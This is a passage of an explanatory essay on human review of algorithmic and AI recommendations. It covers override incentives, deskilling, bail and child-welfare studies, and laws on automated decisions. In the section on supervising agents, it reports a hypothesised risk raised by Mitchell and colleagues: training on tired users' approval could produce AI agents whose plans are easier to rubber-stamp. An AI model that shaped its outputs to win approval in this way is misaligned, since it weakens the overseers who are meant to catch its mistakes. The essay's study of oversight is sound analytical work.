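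An organisation could reduce the imbalance by also holding people responsible for following bad advice. If the official gets blame of 10 for wrongly following the program as well as for wrongly overriding it, the left side of the inequality becomes *q* × (10 + 10). With *t* at 1, she now overrides when *q* is above 11/30, or about 0.37, instead of 0.55. Equal blame removes the bias towards the program, but she is still more cautious about acting on a small doubt than she would be without blame, when she would override at any *q* above 0.10.

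### Skills that fade without use

Time pressure and blame affect what a person does with her doubts about a tool's recommendation, while lost skill affects whether she has those doubts at all and whether they are well founded.

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of how people lose skill when they supervise automated industrial plants. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People keep a skill by using it, so an operator who has only watched for years may be clumsy at the controls. Yet she takes over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusually skilful handling.

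Bainbridge made the same argument about knowledge. People recall quickly what they use often, and they learn which actions work by trying them and seeing the results. She also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned the work by hand, so their skill could hide the problem until a later generation replaced them. The most reliable systems need people least often, so they may require the most spending on training.

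The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. From then on, whether a doctor had the AI's help depended on the examination date. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

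Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex.

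The study has no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. With the AI's help, doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%), which is also lower than the rate before the AI arrived. This suggests that something else did contribute, because if doctors had only got worse at working alone, the AI-assisted rate should have been at least as high as the old one. The centres also did far more examinations in the second period (1,382 against 795), so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired.

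Even if the AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for a highlight on the screen, a habit that could disappear quickly once they worked without the AI. The study did not follow them long enough to tell. It also measured how well doctors worked without the AI, whereas a reviewer has to notice when the tool is wrong.

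If skill does fade, blame makes the effect worse. Suppose the benefits program is wrong on 10% of claims. A skilled official is suspicious of 80% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the correct ones, so her suspicions are right 64% of the time. Her less practised colleague is suspicious of 50% of the wrong ones and 20% of the correct ones, so his are right only 22% of the time. With the blame in the table's third row, overriding requires a *q* above 0.55, so she acts on her suspicions and he never does. Without that blame both would act, but almost four in five of his overrides would be mistakes.

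### Supervising agents

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who supervise agents do less of the work that would keep their judgement sharp. They point out that users have to pursue their own goals while also judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe, and that the steps often come faster than users can read them. Some users may never acquire the skill if they start using agents before they have learned the task.

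Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval, and a tired user may approve a plan because it is fluent and easy to skim. If developers treat that approval as a sign of a good plan, training could produce agents whose plans are even easier to approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk but give no measurements of it happening.

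The article is an argument based on other people's research, and its evidence varies in strength. It draws on online accounts by programmers who find supervision dull, and on an early study in which people who used a language model to write essays had weaker brain connectivity. Neither is evidence that someone who has supervised agents for a year catches fewer of the agents' mistakes. Some of the problems the article describes, such as tiredness after a long session, would go away with rest, while a lost skill would take practice to restore.

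Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The difference in the task will make adapting harder, but it doesn't rule it out.

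### Where the discretion goes

When front-line officials stop making choices, somebody else usually makes them. The Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this shift in 2002, and *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) updated the account. They write about large agencies that issue decisions in bulk, such as tax and benefits offices, and make no claims about courts, schools or the police.

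According to Bovens and Zouridis, Dutch officials in the 1970s often knew applicants personally and had few detailed rules to follow. This sometimes hurt applicants. Women students got smaller grants because officials assumed they could sew their own clothes. At first, computers only printed the officials' decisions. Later, officials became "screen-level" bureaucrats, who typed in forms and checked the decisions that came out. Finally, the software took over most cases, and the people who designed it made the important choices.

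By 2014 a computer made 77% of initial Dutch child benefit decisions. The tax authority's computers decided about 90% of 11 million yearly returns. Officials handled the rest, but the system's designers had already set the rules that selected which returns they saw.

The designers' choices are often small and technical, such as which database counts as proof of income or what the program should do when a date is missing. Zouridis and colleagues found that in two old Dutch systems, even the IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the software. Ministers and senior managers still have the formal power to approve changes, but they can hardly supervise choices they cannot identify.

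Researchers disagree about how much discretion officials lose. According to Zouridis and colleagues, a 2007 study by Frans Jorna and Pieter Wagenaar found that front-line staff in such agencies keep their freedom to interpret cases, and that computers conceal it. An official can no longer easily change the result, but she can choose how to describe the applicant. Poland's job counsellors did this by adjusting answers on the questionnaire to get the profile they wanted.

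The override inequality helps to explain why officials would change the data they enter instead of overriding the tool. An override takes time and leaves a record with the official's name on it. Choosing a different answer from a list takes a second and looks like ordinary data entry, so both *t* and *K* are close to zero. Rules that make overrides difficult may therefore lead officials to exercise their judgement through data entry, where managers can't review it and applicants can't contest it.

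Officials can adjust answers in this way only while they enter the data. For Dutch child benefit, when a birth is registered, the computer prepares an application, which the parents check online. In most cases no official enters anything, so officials have no answers to adjust.

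## When human review improves the result, and how to make it work

Even an official with plenty of time and no fear of blame can make a tool's results worse if she overrides it in the wrong cases. Finding out whether her review helps requires comparing her results alone, the tool's results alone, and their results together. Many studies never measure the tool alone, so even when they show that the tool helps people, they can't show that human review improves the tool's results.

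### Better than people, worse than the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, AI did alone, and the two did together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, combinations beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large gain, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

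The loss came from decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options. Combinations fell 0.27 short in these tasks but gained 0.19 in creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Courts and benefits offices mostly use their tools for decisions.

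Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination performed worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment that produced both results with the same screen layout, participant pool and AI accuracy.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
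|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People could have improved on the AI in both tasks. If the person and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them was right on 88% of the reviews (1 − 0.27 × 0.45) and 95% of the birds (1 − 0.27 × 0.19). Participants came close to that limit with the birds but fell 19 percentage points short of it with the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are poor at a task are also poor at judging when to trust the AI. This hypothesis fits the aircraft experiment, in which the less skilled public accepted more wrong advice than West Point cadets.

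The same researchers have since built a review that AI agents update as new experiments appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, they fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so the exact figures may change. The review also covers only generative AI, so it leaves out simple risk scores like those used in courts. Still, its studies hardly overlap with the earlier ones, and they show the same pattern.

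### Judges who overrode a bail tool

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied the quality of overrides in 37,855 decisions by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode the tool in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

A judge may override a tool simply because she wants to release more people than its designers did. To exclude that disagreement, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared those 80 with the 80 who had the lowest risk scores. A judge who disagreed with the tool only about the threshold would release the same 80, so any gap in misconduct comes from her choice of whom to release.

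Nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. But the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and the most lenient judges released nearly everyone with a low score. Their cases show roughly how all low-scoring defendants would behave if released, including those stricter judges jailed.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. The remaining 10% beat the tool. Meehl had wanted someone to count how often experts are right when they say a case is different, and most of these judges were not right often enough to improve on the tool.

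The better and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their override rates don't show which judges were better. The better judges seem to have made better use of facts that the tool lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release.

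The city could not let the best judges override the tool and require the rest to follow it, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show which judges are best. The method also depends on judges having only one lawful aim. Bail judges in this city meet that condition because they may consider only the risk of misconduct, but the same comparison would count the mercy that Virginia's sentencing judges showed young offenders as a mistake.

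### Trials that hid the tool from judges

Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment in about half the cases. This tool scores risk from a defendant's age and criminal history and recommends for or against cash bail. The team's first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that seeing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

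Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, then asked whether the tool made the judge more accurate. Randomisation let them answer without knowing how the people who had to post bail would have behaved if released without it. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants, and the judge releases 740 in each half without bail. Without the tool, 560 behave well and 180 don't. With the tool, 570 behave well and 170 don't, so there are 10 fewer bad releases. The two halves contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released, so releasing 10 more of them also means demanding bail needlessly from 10 fewer, which brings the total to 20 errors prevented.

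In the real interim data on 1,891 first arrests, seeing the tool's recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when it was hidden and 75.5% when it was visible. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved well.

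This need not contradict the findings of Angelova and colleagues, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues tested how well a tool ranks defendants, after adjusting its threshold to match each judge's release rate. The Dane County analysis tested the recommendations as they stood, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. A tool can rank people well and still give bad recommendations if its threshold is wrong. The office could then correct the threshold, which would be easier than relying on judges to correct each case.

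In a second trial, in four Utah counties, judges decided from written files without a hearing and were harsher than the tool. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges demanded cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases when they couldn't see the tool and 46.1% when they could. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm one thinks a needless demand for bail does compared with a new crime. The more weight one gives to the harm of bail, the better the tool looks. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of such tools in criminal courts, concludes that they have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

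### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created an unplanned test of whether staff could resist a tool's mistakes. Call workers there decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, they have had a tool that estimates the risk that each child in the family will be removed from home and the risk that the child will be reported to the hotline again. It displays the highest result as a score from 1 to 20. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the worker can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

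A fault made some of the tool's database searches return zero even when the family's records contained something, so some of the scores it displayed were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

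The screen did not show when a score was wrong, but the workers had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves, which gave them evidence independent of the score. An insurance doctor who spends seconds on each claim, or an official whose screen shows only "refuse", has much less of this evidence.

The fault was a fairly mild test, because most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. Workers followed the wrong scores less often, but they may still have missed most of them. Workers also consider things other than risk, so some of their departures from the scores probably had other reasons, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

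### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that call for a person to oversee algorithms in government. Green argues that these policies assume, without testing it, that people can do this reliably, while most research suggests they cannot. He considers such rules worse than useless because they let an agency justify adopting a faulty or controversial tool by saying that a person is watching it, and let the agency and the vendor blame that person when the tool does harm.

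The hotline study and some research on officials' deference to algorithms are evidence against the first step of this argument. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) distinguished automation bias from "selective adherence", which means following advice when it fits what one already believes. Their experiments did not find blanket deference to algorithms. In one of them, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person it was about, but this pattern did not reappear among the civil servants they tested.

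An official who practises selective adherence, accepting a recommendation when it agrees with her prejudices, is using her discretion, but she is not correcting the tool's errors and may be adding her own. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of miscalculated sentencing recommendations in Maryland, where judges tended to discount those that were mistakenly too high but follow those that were mistakenly too low for violent offences.

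The hotline study shows that some staff can resist a tool's mistakes, so Green's claim is too strong if it means that people never can. Most of his argument still holds, because a rule that merely requires a person does not ensure that the person is in the hotline workers' position. Green proposes that before an agency uses a tool, it justify in writing why the tool suits the decision and give evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public review and approve this justification. He does not want governments to drop human oversight and trust the algorithms instead.

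An agency may have no evidence about its own staff until they have used the tool on real people. It could get that evidence by running a limited trial in which it hides the recommendation in some cases, as in Dane County.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, also considers oversight effective only if it tangibly improves outcomes (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). Where staff rely heavily on a tool's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to presume that the system is in effect running automatically. This is practical guidance, separate from the legal duties of oversight.

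### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

An official who records her own decision before seeing the tool's recommendation can compare the two. Recording the decision first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found in an experiment that such steps can reduce over-reliance on AI.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested an algorithm that took account of a person's first prediction and offered advice only when its own assessment was likely to be more accurate. People who got this selective advice made better predictions than people who got advice every time, who often failed to notice when it was especially useful. The gain may have come more from the timing of the advice than from the first prediction, so the study only partly supports having people decide before they see advice.

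A record of the decisions made before and after seeing the recommendation also shows the effect of the advice. Suppose an official decides 1,000 claims and changes 100 of her decisions after seeing the recommendation. If 70 of the changes correct a mistake and 30 introduce one, the advice has reduced her errors by 40. An override rate wouldn't show how many mistakes the advice corrected or introduced. The main drawback is the time this takes, because she has to read every file properly before she sees the tool's answer. If she is too busy for that, she may enter a quick guess and then accept whatever the tool recommends.

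### Explanations she can check

Designers often add an explanation or a confidence score to a recommendation, and the EDPS recommends both. An office should test whether an explanation leads officials to reject more of the wrong recommendations without also rejecting more of the right ones. An explanation may fail this test even if people like it and trust the tool more because of it.

The pooled evidence on explanations is mixed. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI that came with explanations. But that result compares different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. It also measures the gain over people working alone, which would rise if explanations merely led people to follow a good tool more often.

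The content of an explanation probably matters more than whether there is one. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Facebook's News Feed in which explanations helped people understand how the system worked but not judge whether its output was right. At the benefits office, the explanation "employer reported $900 in March" would help an official because she can compare the figure with a payslip. "Income too high" would give her no more to check than Robodebt's letters gave recipients.

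### Planting errors to measure the reviewers

An office can test how well its officials review recommendations by including some it knows are wrong, then stopping any they accept before a letter goes out. Anthropic tested approval of its coding agent's commands this way, and its testers stopped fewer than one in seven of the dangerous commands.

Suppose officials catch 30 of 50 planted errors, or 60%. The standard error, which measures how far chance might move this figure, is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 50, or about 0.069. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 74%. The office therefore can't tell whether its officials miss about a quarter of such errors or more than half. To halve the width of the interval, it would have to plant 200 errors, four times as many.

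| Planted errors | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 60% | 46% to 74% |
| 200 | 120 | 60% | 53% to 67% |
| 800 | 480 | 60% | 57% to 63% |

Even 50 planted errors would be enough to expose very weak review. If officials caught only 5, the office would know it had a serious problem without planting more.

The planted errors have to resemble the tool's real ones. Officials may catch nearly every refusal that gives a claimant's age as 200 but miss a subtle misreading of the rule on irregular hours. The office also needs to count how many correct recommendations these officials reject, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

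Planting errors might also improve review, since people are better at finding things that are more common, but it would take many planted errors. In an office with 200 real errors in 10,000 recommendations, planting 50 more would raise the error rate only from 2% to 2.5%, which hardly anyone would notice. If the office planted enough to keep officials alert, they would spend much of their time on invented mistakes. Anthropic's experiment measured how well people reviewed, but did not test whether planting errors makes them review better.

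### Deciding some cases without the tool

If the office hides the recommendation in a random tenth of its cases, officials keep practising on whole files, and managers can compare decisions made with and without the tool, as in Dane County. They can tell whether the tool improves decisions if they can later establish which decisions were right. Claimants in that tenth may get worse decisions if the tool is good, so the office should keep the share small and leave out cases where a mistake would do severe harm.

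Comparing officials' decisions with and without the tool becomes less reliable over time. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* warns that people who repeatedly see an algorithm's advice may absorb its biases, so decisions they make without the tool may come to resemble its recommendations. An office can reduce this problem by measuring its officials' accuracy before introducing the tool.

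Such a trial can also show in which kinds of case a judge decides better with the tool's recommendation visible, and Ben-Michael and colleagues set out a method for finding them. They add a stricter rule that the recommendation should replace the person's decision only where this would reduce the harm from errors even under the least favourable assumption about the outcomes nobody observed. This is a sensible precaution for an office that can't see what happened to the claimants it refused.

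### Equal reasons and smaller caseloads

Britain's Home Office asks caseworkers to explain their decisions only when they reject the tool's advice. An office could remove that imbalance by asking officials for a short reason whether they accept or reject the advice.

The evidence for requiring reasons both for following a recommendation and for departing from it is indirect. Albright's findings in Kentucky suggest that a recommendation changes decisions partly by protecting the judge from blame, and requiring reasons either way would partly offset that effect. But Allegheny County's workers departed from wrong scores even when only a departure needed a supervisor's approval. An office could test the requirement directly by applying it to randomly chosen teams and comparing how many planted errors each team catches.

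Scrutinizing reviewers more closely does not necessarily make them review better. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias, and suggest this might matter for elected judges. But in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges more often followed the tool's advice to detain before an election, and this did little to reduce misconduct. If the public blames a judge only for releasing the wrong person, scrutiny gives her a reason to detain people but not to check whether the tool is right.

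Limiting caseloads gives officials enough time to review each file. An official who needs ten minutes per file and has six hours a day for reading can review 36 files. If 90 arrive, either 54 will go through unread or each will get only four minutes. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies linking time pressure and complex tasks to over-reliance, but those studies don't establish how many files are too many. The office could find out by giving comparable teams different caseloads and planting the same errors in each.

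If the office can't afford more staff, it could have officials read 36 of the 90 files properly instead of glancing at all of them. A few should be a random sample, to show how often the tool is wrong, and the rest should be those where a mistake would do the most harm. Research on dividing the work gives this some support. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a method for medical diagnosis that left some cases to the machine and had people concentrate on the others, which was more accurate than either working alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, people and AI together also did better when they handled different parts of a task, though this too is a comparison between experiments rather than a direct test.

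### Rules written in advance

People might also avoid hurried decisions by deciding beforehand. Yan's 2026 permissions experiment tested this with ordinary users of an AI agent. Before the simulated day began, 35 participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data.

The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for them to make during the day. In total, they faced unrequested actions 245 times. Their "never" rules blocked 31 of these, their "allow" rules let 15 through, and the other 199 came back as prompts. They approved 133 of those prompts, or 67%. People who had written no rules and had to review every action approved only 40% of the same seven unrequested actions.

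As a result, the rule-writers blocked about 20 percentage points less of what they should have blocked than people who decided case by case. They got 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but did not reliably save time, counting the time they spent writing rules. They felt no less in control.

Yan recruited some extra participants for the rules group alone instead of assigning everyone at random, so the comparison is flawed. It is also unclear from the experiment why people with rules approved more, though they may have felt the rules were already protecting them.

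The "never" rules blocked every action they covered, but people wrote too few of them. A benefits office could make the same mistake. If its rule is "Use judgement in difficult cases", a tired official at the end of the day still has to make the decision, as people did under the "ask" rules. With a rule such as "No refusal goes to a family with children until someone has telephoned them", she knows in advance what she has to do.

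## How the law separates advice from decision

In many countries, people have legal rights when a machine makes a decision about them, such as a right to learn how the program works or to have a person review it. But several of the most important rights apply only if the machine decided alone. If a benefits official clicks "accept" before a refusal goes out, the office can argue that she made the decision and that the claimant has none of these rights.

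People have much stronger legal rights against fully automated decisions than against partly automated ones, although the risks differ far less. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, notes that many risks of discrimination are similar for both, because people may simply follow the computer's recommendation. Courts and legislators have therefore had to work out how much officials must do before a decision counts as their own.

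### A credit score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

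The leading case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its methods in broad terms. It would not disclose the factors or their weights, calling them trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the score could itself be the decision. It applied three conditions, all of which must be met.

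First, there must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but the Court read it broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's score met this condition because software produced it by profiling, or using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Third, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The German court had found that the bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when a consumer's score was too low. The bank therefore drew strongly on the score, which significantly affected the applicant.

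The Court treated SCHUFA's calculation of the score as the decision, which happened before the bank acted and involved no person. The bank's reliance on the score mattered only to the third condition, the effect on the applicant. The Court did not rule that a bank's own decision becomes automated if its staff rely heavily on a score, nor did it decide whether anyone at the bank had reviewed the application properly.

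The Court wanted to close a loophole. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank might have to explain its own decision, but it would generally not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so people are protected even if they never object. A score like SCHUFA's is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The German court doubted that German law provided an exception, because that law regulated how lenders use scores but not how agencies create them.

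Under the judgment, a tool's actual level of automation matters, whatever its maker says about who decides. But a bank would also draw strongly on an accurate score if its staff studied every application and still followed the score nearly every time. That may be acceptable in SCHUFA's case, since the applicant needs the agency's information however careful the bank is. The result is harder to predict for a lender that refuses, say, 70% of people with low scores, because the Court set no percentage.

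In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make fully automated decisions, instead of a right not to be subject to them. The proposal would also let a company use the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. These changes would make full automation easier to justify, but the law would still distinguish decisions a machine makes alone from other decisions.

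### Two reviewers at Uber

Unlike SCHUFA, which employed nobody to review its scores, Uber said it had reviewers, and courts in Amsterdam had to decide whether their involvement meant that its decisions were not fully automated. Four drivers had lost their accounts for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports Uber's explanation that software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team considered other facts and made the final decision. The lower court accepted this explanation. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, Uber had said that the two employees must agree before it deactivated an account.

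In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that it had contacted the three or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the reviewers worked in Kraków, and that Uber had not shown that their work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for drivers the team had spoken to between a temporary block and a final decision.

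The fourth driver had a personal interview before Uber deactivated the account. The court found that this made real human intervention plausible enough.

The review was inadequate, then, because Uber could not show that it had made a difference. The Kraków team may have studied every case, but Uber held the records and the drivers could not see them, so it was fair to expect Uber to provide the evidence. An interview is only indirect evidence, however, because a company could interview every driver and still follow its software every time.

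Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), describes how the court, in these and related cases, ordered companies to disclose the factors behind automated decisions and their relative weights, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. But the court limited this right to decisions made by machine alone, and the fourth driver's request failed because of the interview. Metikoš thinks people need an explanation whenever an algorithm has a crucial role. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request even though the decision was not fully automated.

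In a later case against Uber, the Dutch data protection authority found no human intervention when the company suspended drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, or when it deactivated them temporarily or permanently for low ratings. The authority fined Uber €824.99 million in August 2026, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The CNIL, France's data protection authority, had received the original complaint, which was made on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

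Uber disputes this. In a Reuters report carried by Euronext, it said it had never automated permanent deactivations and that its fraud suspensions were usually brief. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber will appeal. If the decision stands, a later human review will not excuse an automatic suspension, because a driver who can't work for several days has already lost income.

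### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes them as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that depends on safeguards.

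The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) sets out the rules in four articles.

| Article | What it does |
|---|---|
| 22A | Treats a significant decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it |
| 22B | Restricts such decisions when they use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity |
| 22C | Requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it |
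| 22D | Lets ministers specify, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful involvement |

The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the term to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (March 2026), is more specific. In every case, the reviewer should assess the decision early enough to affect it, and have both the influence and the authority to change the outcome. She should also understand the system's limits and take account of the data behind the decision.

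Occasional spot checks are not enough human involvement. If an official reads 36 of 90 files properly, the office must treat the other 54 as automated decisions and give those claimants the safeguards. If she only glances at all 90, it probably has to treat them all as automated. Entering data does not count as involvement either, so Poland's job counsellors could not have met the requirement just by typing in people's answers.

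Under the ICO's guidance, a system that only applies a rule somebody has already set, such as a list of accepted payment cards, may not be making a decision of its own. Robodebt and MiDAS also worked mainly by written rules, and an agency with a similar system might claim this exclusion. The claim should fail because working out a debt from someone's pay records involves analysing personal information, but the guidance would be clearer if it included such a case.

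The Act sets a much lower standard of human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision with a five-day veto period would apparently not count as entirely automated, even if nobody opened the file, because somebody could have objected.

The new rules give most organisations less reason to pretend that a human was involved in a decision. An office that does not use sensitive data can now openly automate a decision if it provides the four safeguards, whereas under the old law it needed one of the exceptions. It may still prefer to claim human involvement and avoid the safeguards. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment*, published in May 2026, mentions evidence that organisations apply "meaningful human involvement" inconsistently.

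### A duty to ask whether the program works

The safeguards in Article 22C do not apply when an official is meaningfully involved in a decision, even if the program strongly influenced her. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that an older rule of English public law can protect people in these cases.

The rule comes from a dispute in the 1970s over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council dropped its predecessor's plan to replace selective grammar schools with comprehensives. It then had little time to select pupils for the next school year, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education minister called the decision unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the old plan.

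The House of Lords ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers' help.

Huq would apply the same duty to an official who relies on a program. The official would need to inquire into the program's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the claim. The more she relies on the program, the further she would need to inquire. For example, an office that knows only its program's overall accuracy can't tell whether the program does much worse on claims from people with irregular hours.

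The main difficulty is that courts largely leave public bodies to decide what to investigate. In the 2014 case *Plantagenet Alliance*, the High Court explained that a judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, not merely because more inquiries would have been sensible.

The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks it is strict enough, because when an office relies heavily on a program, information about the program's reliability can become essential to a rational decision. *Balajigari*, a 2019 case, supports this view. The Court of Appeal held there that the wider an authority's discretion is, the more important it is that the authority has the relevant information.

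Huq is probably right that a court could intervene if an office had never asked for evidence about its program. The argument is weaker against an office that has read the vendor's test results and found them reassuring, even if an expert would have wanted more. A claimant would also have to go to court to enforce the duty, and she might not know that the office had used a program.

### California: sole and primary reliance

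California has tried to regulate reliance directly through an employment law, SB 947. The state enacted it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), the office of the law's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, described it as the first such law in the United States.

The bill text reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) distinguishes two degrees of reliance. An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the decision. The employee can ask for a description of their own data that the system used. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output,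 or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

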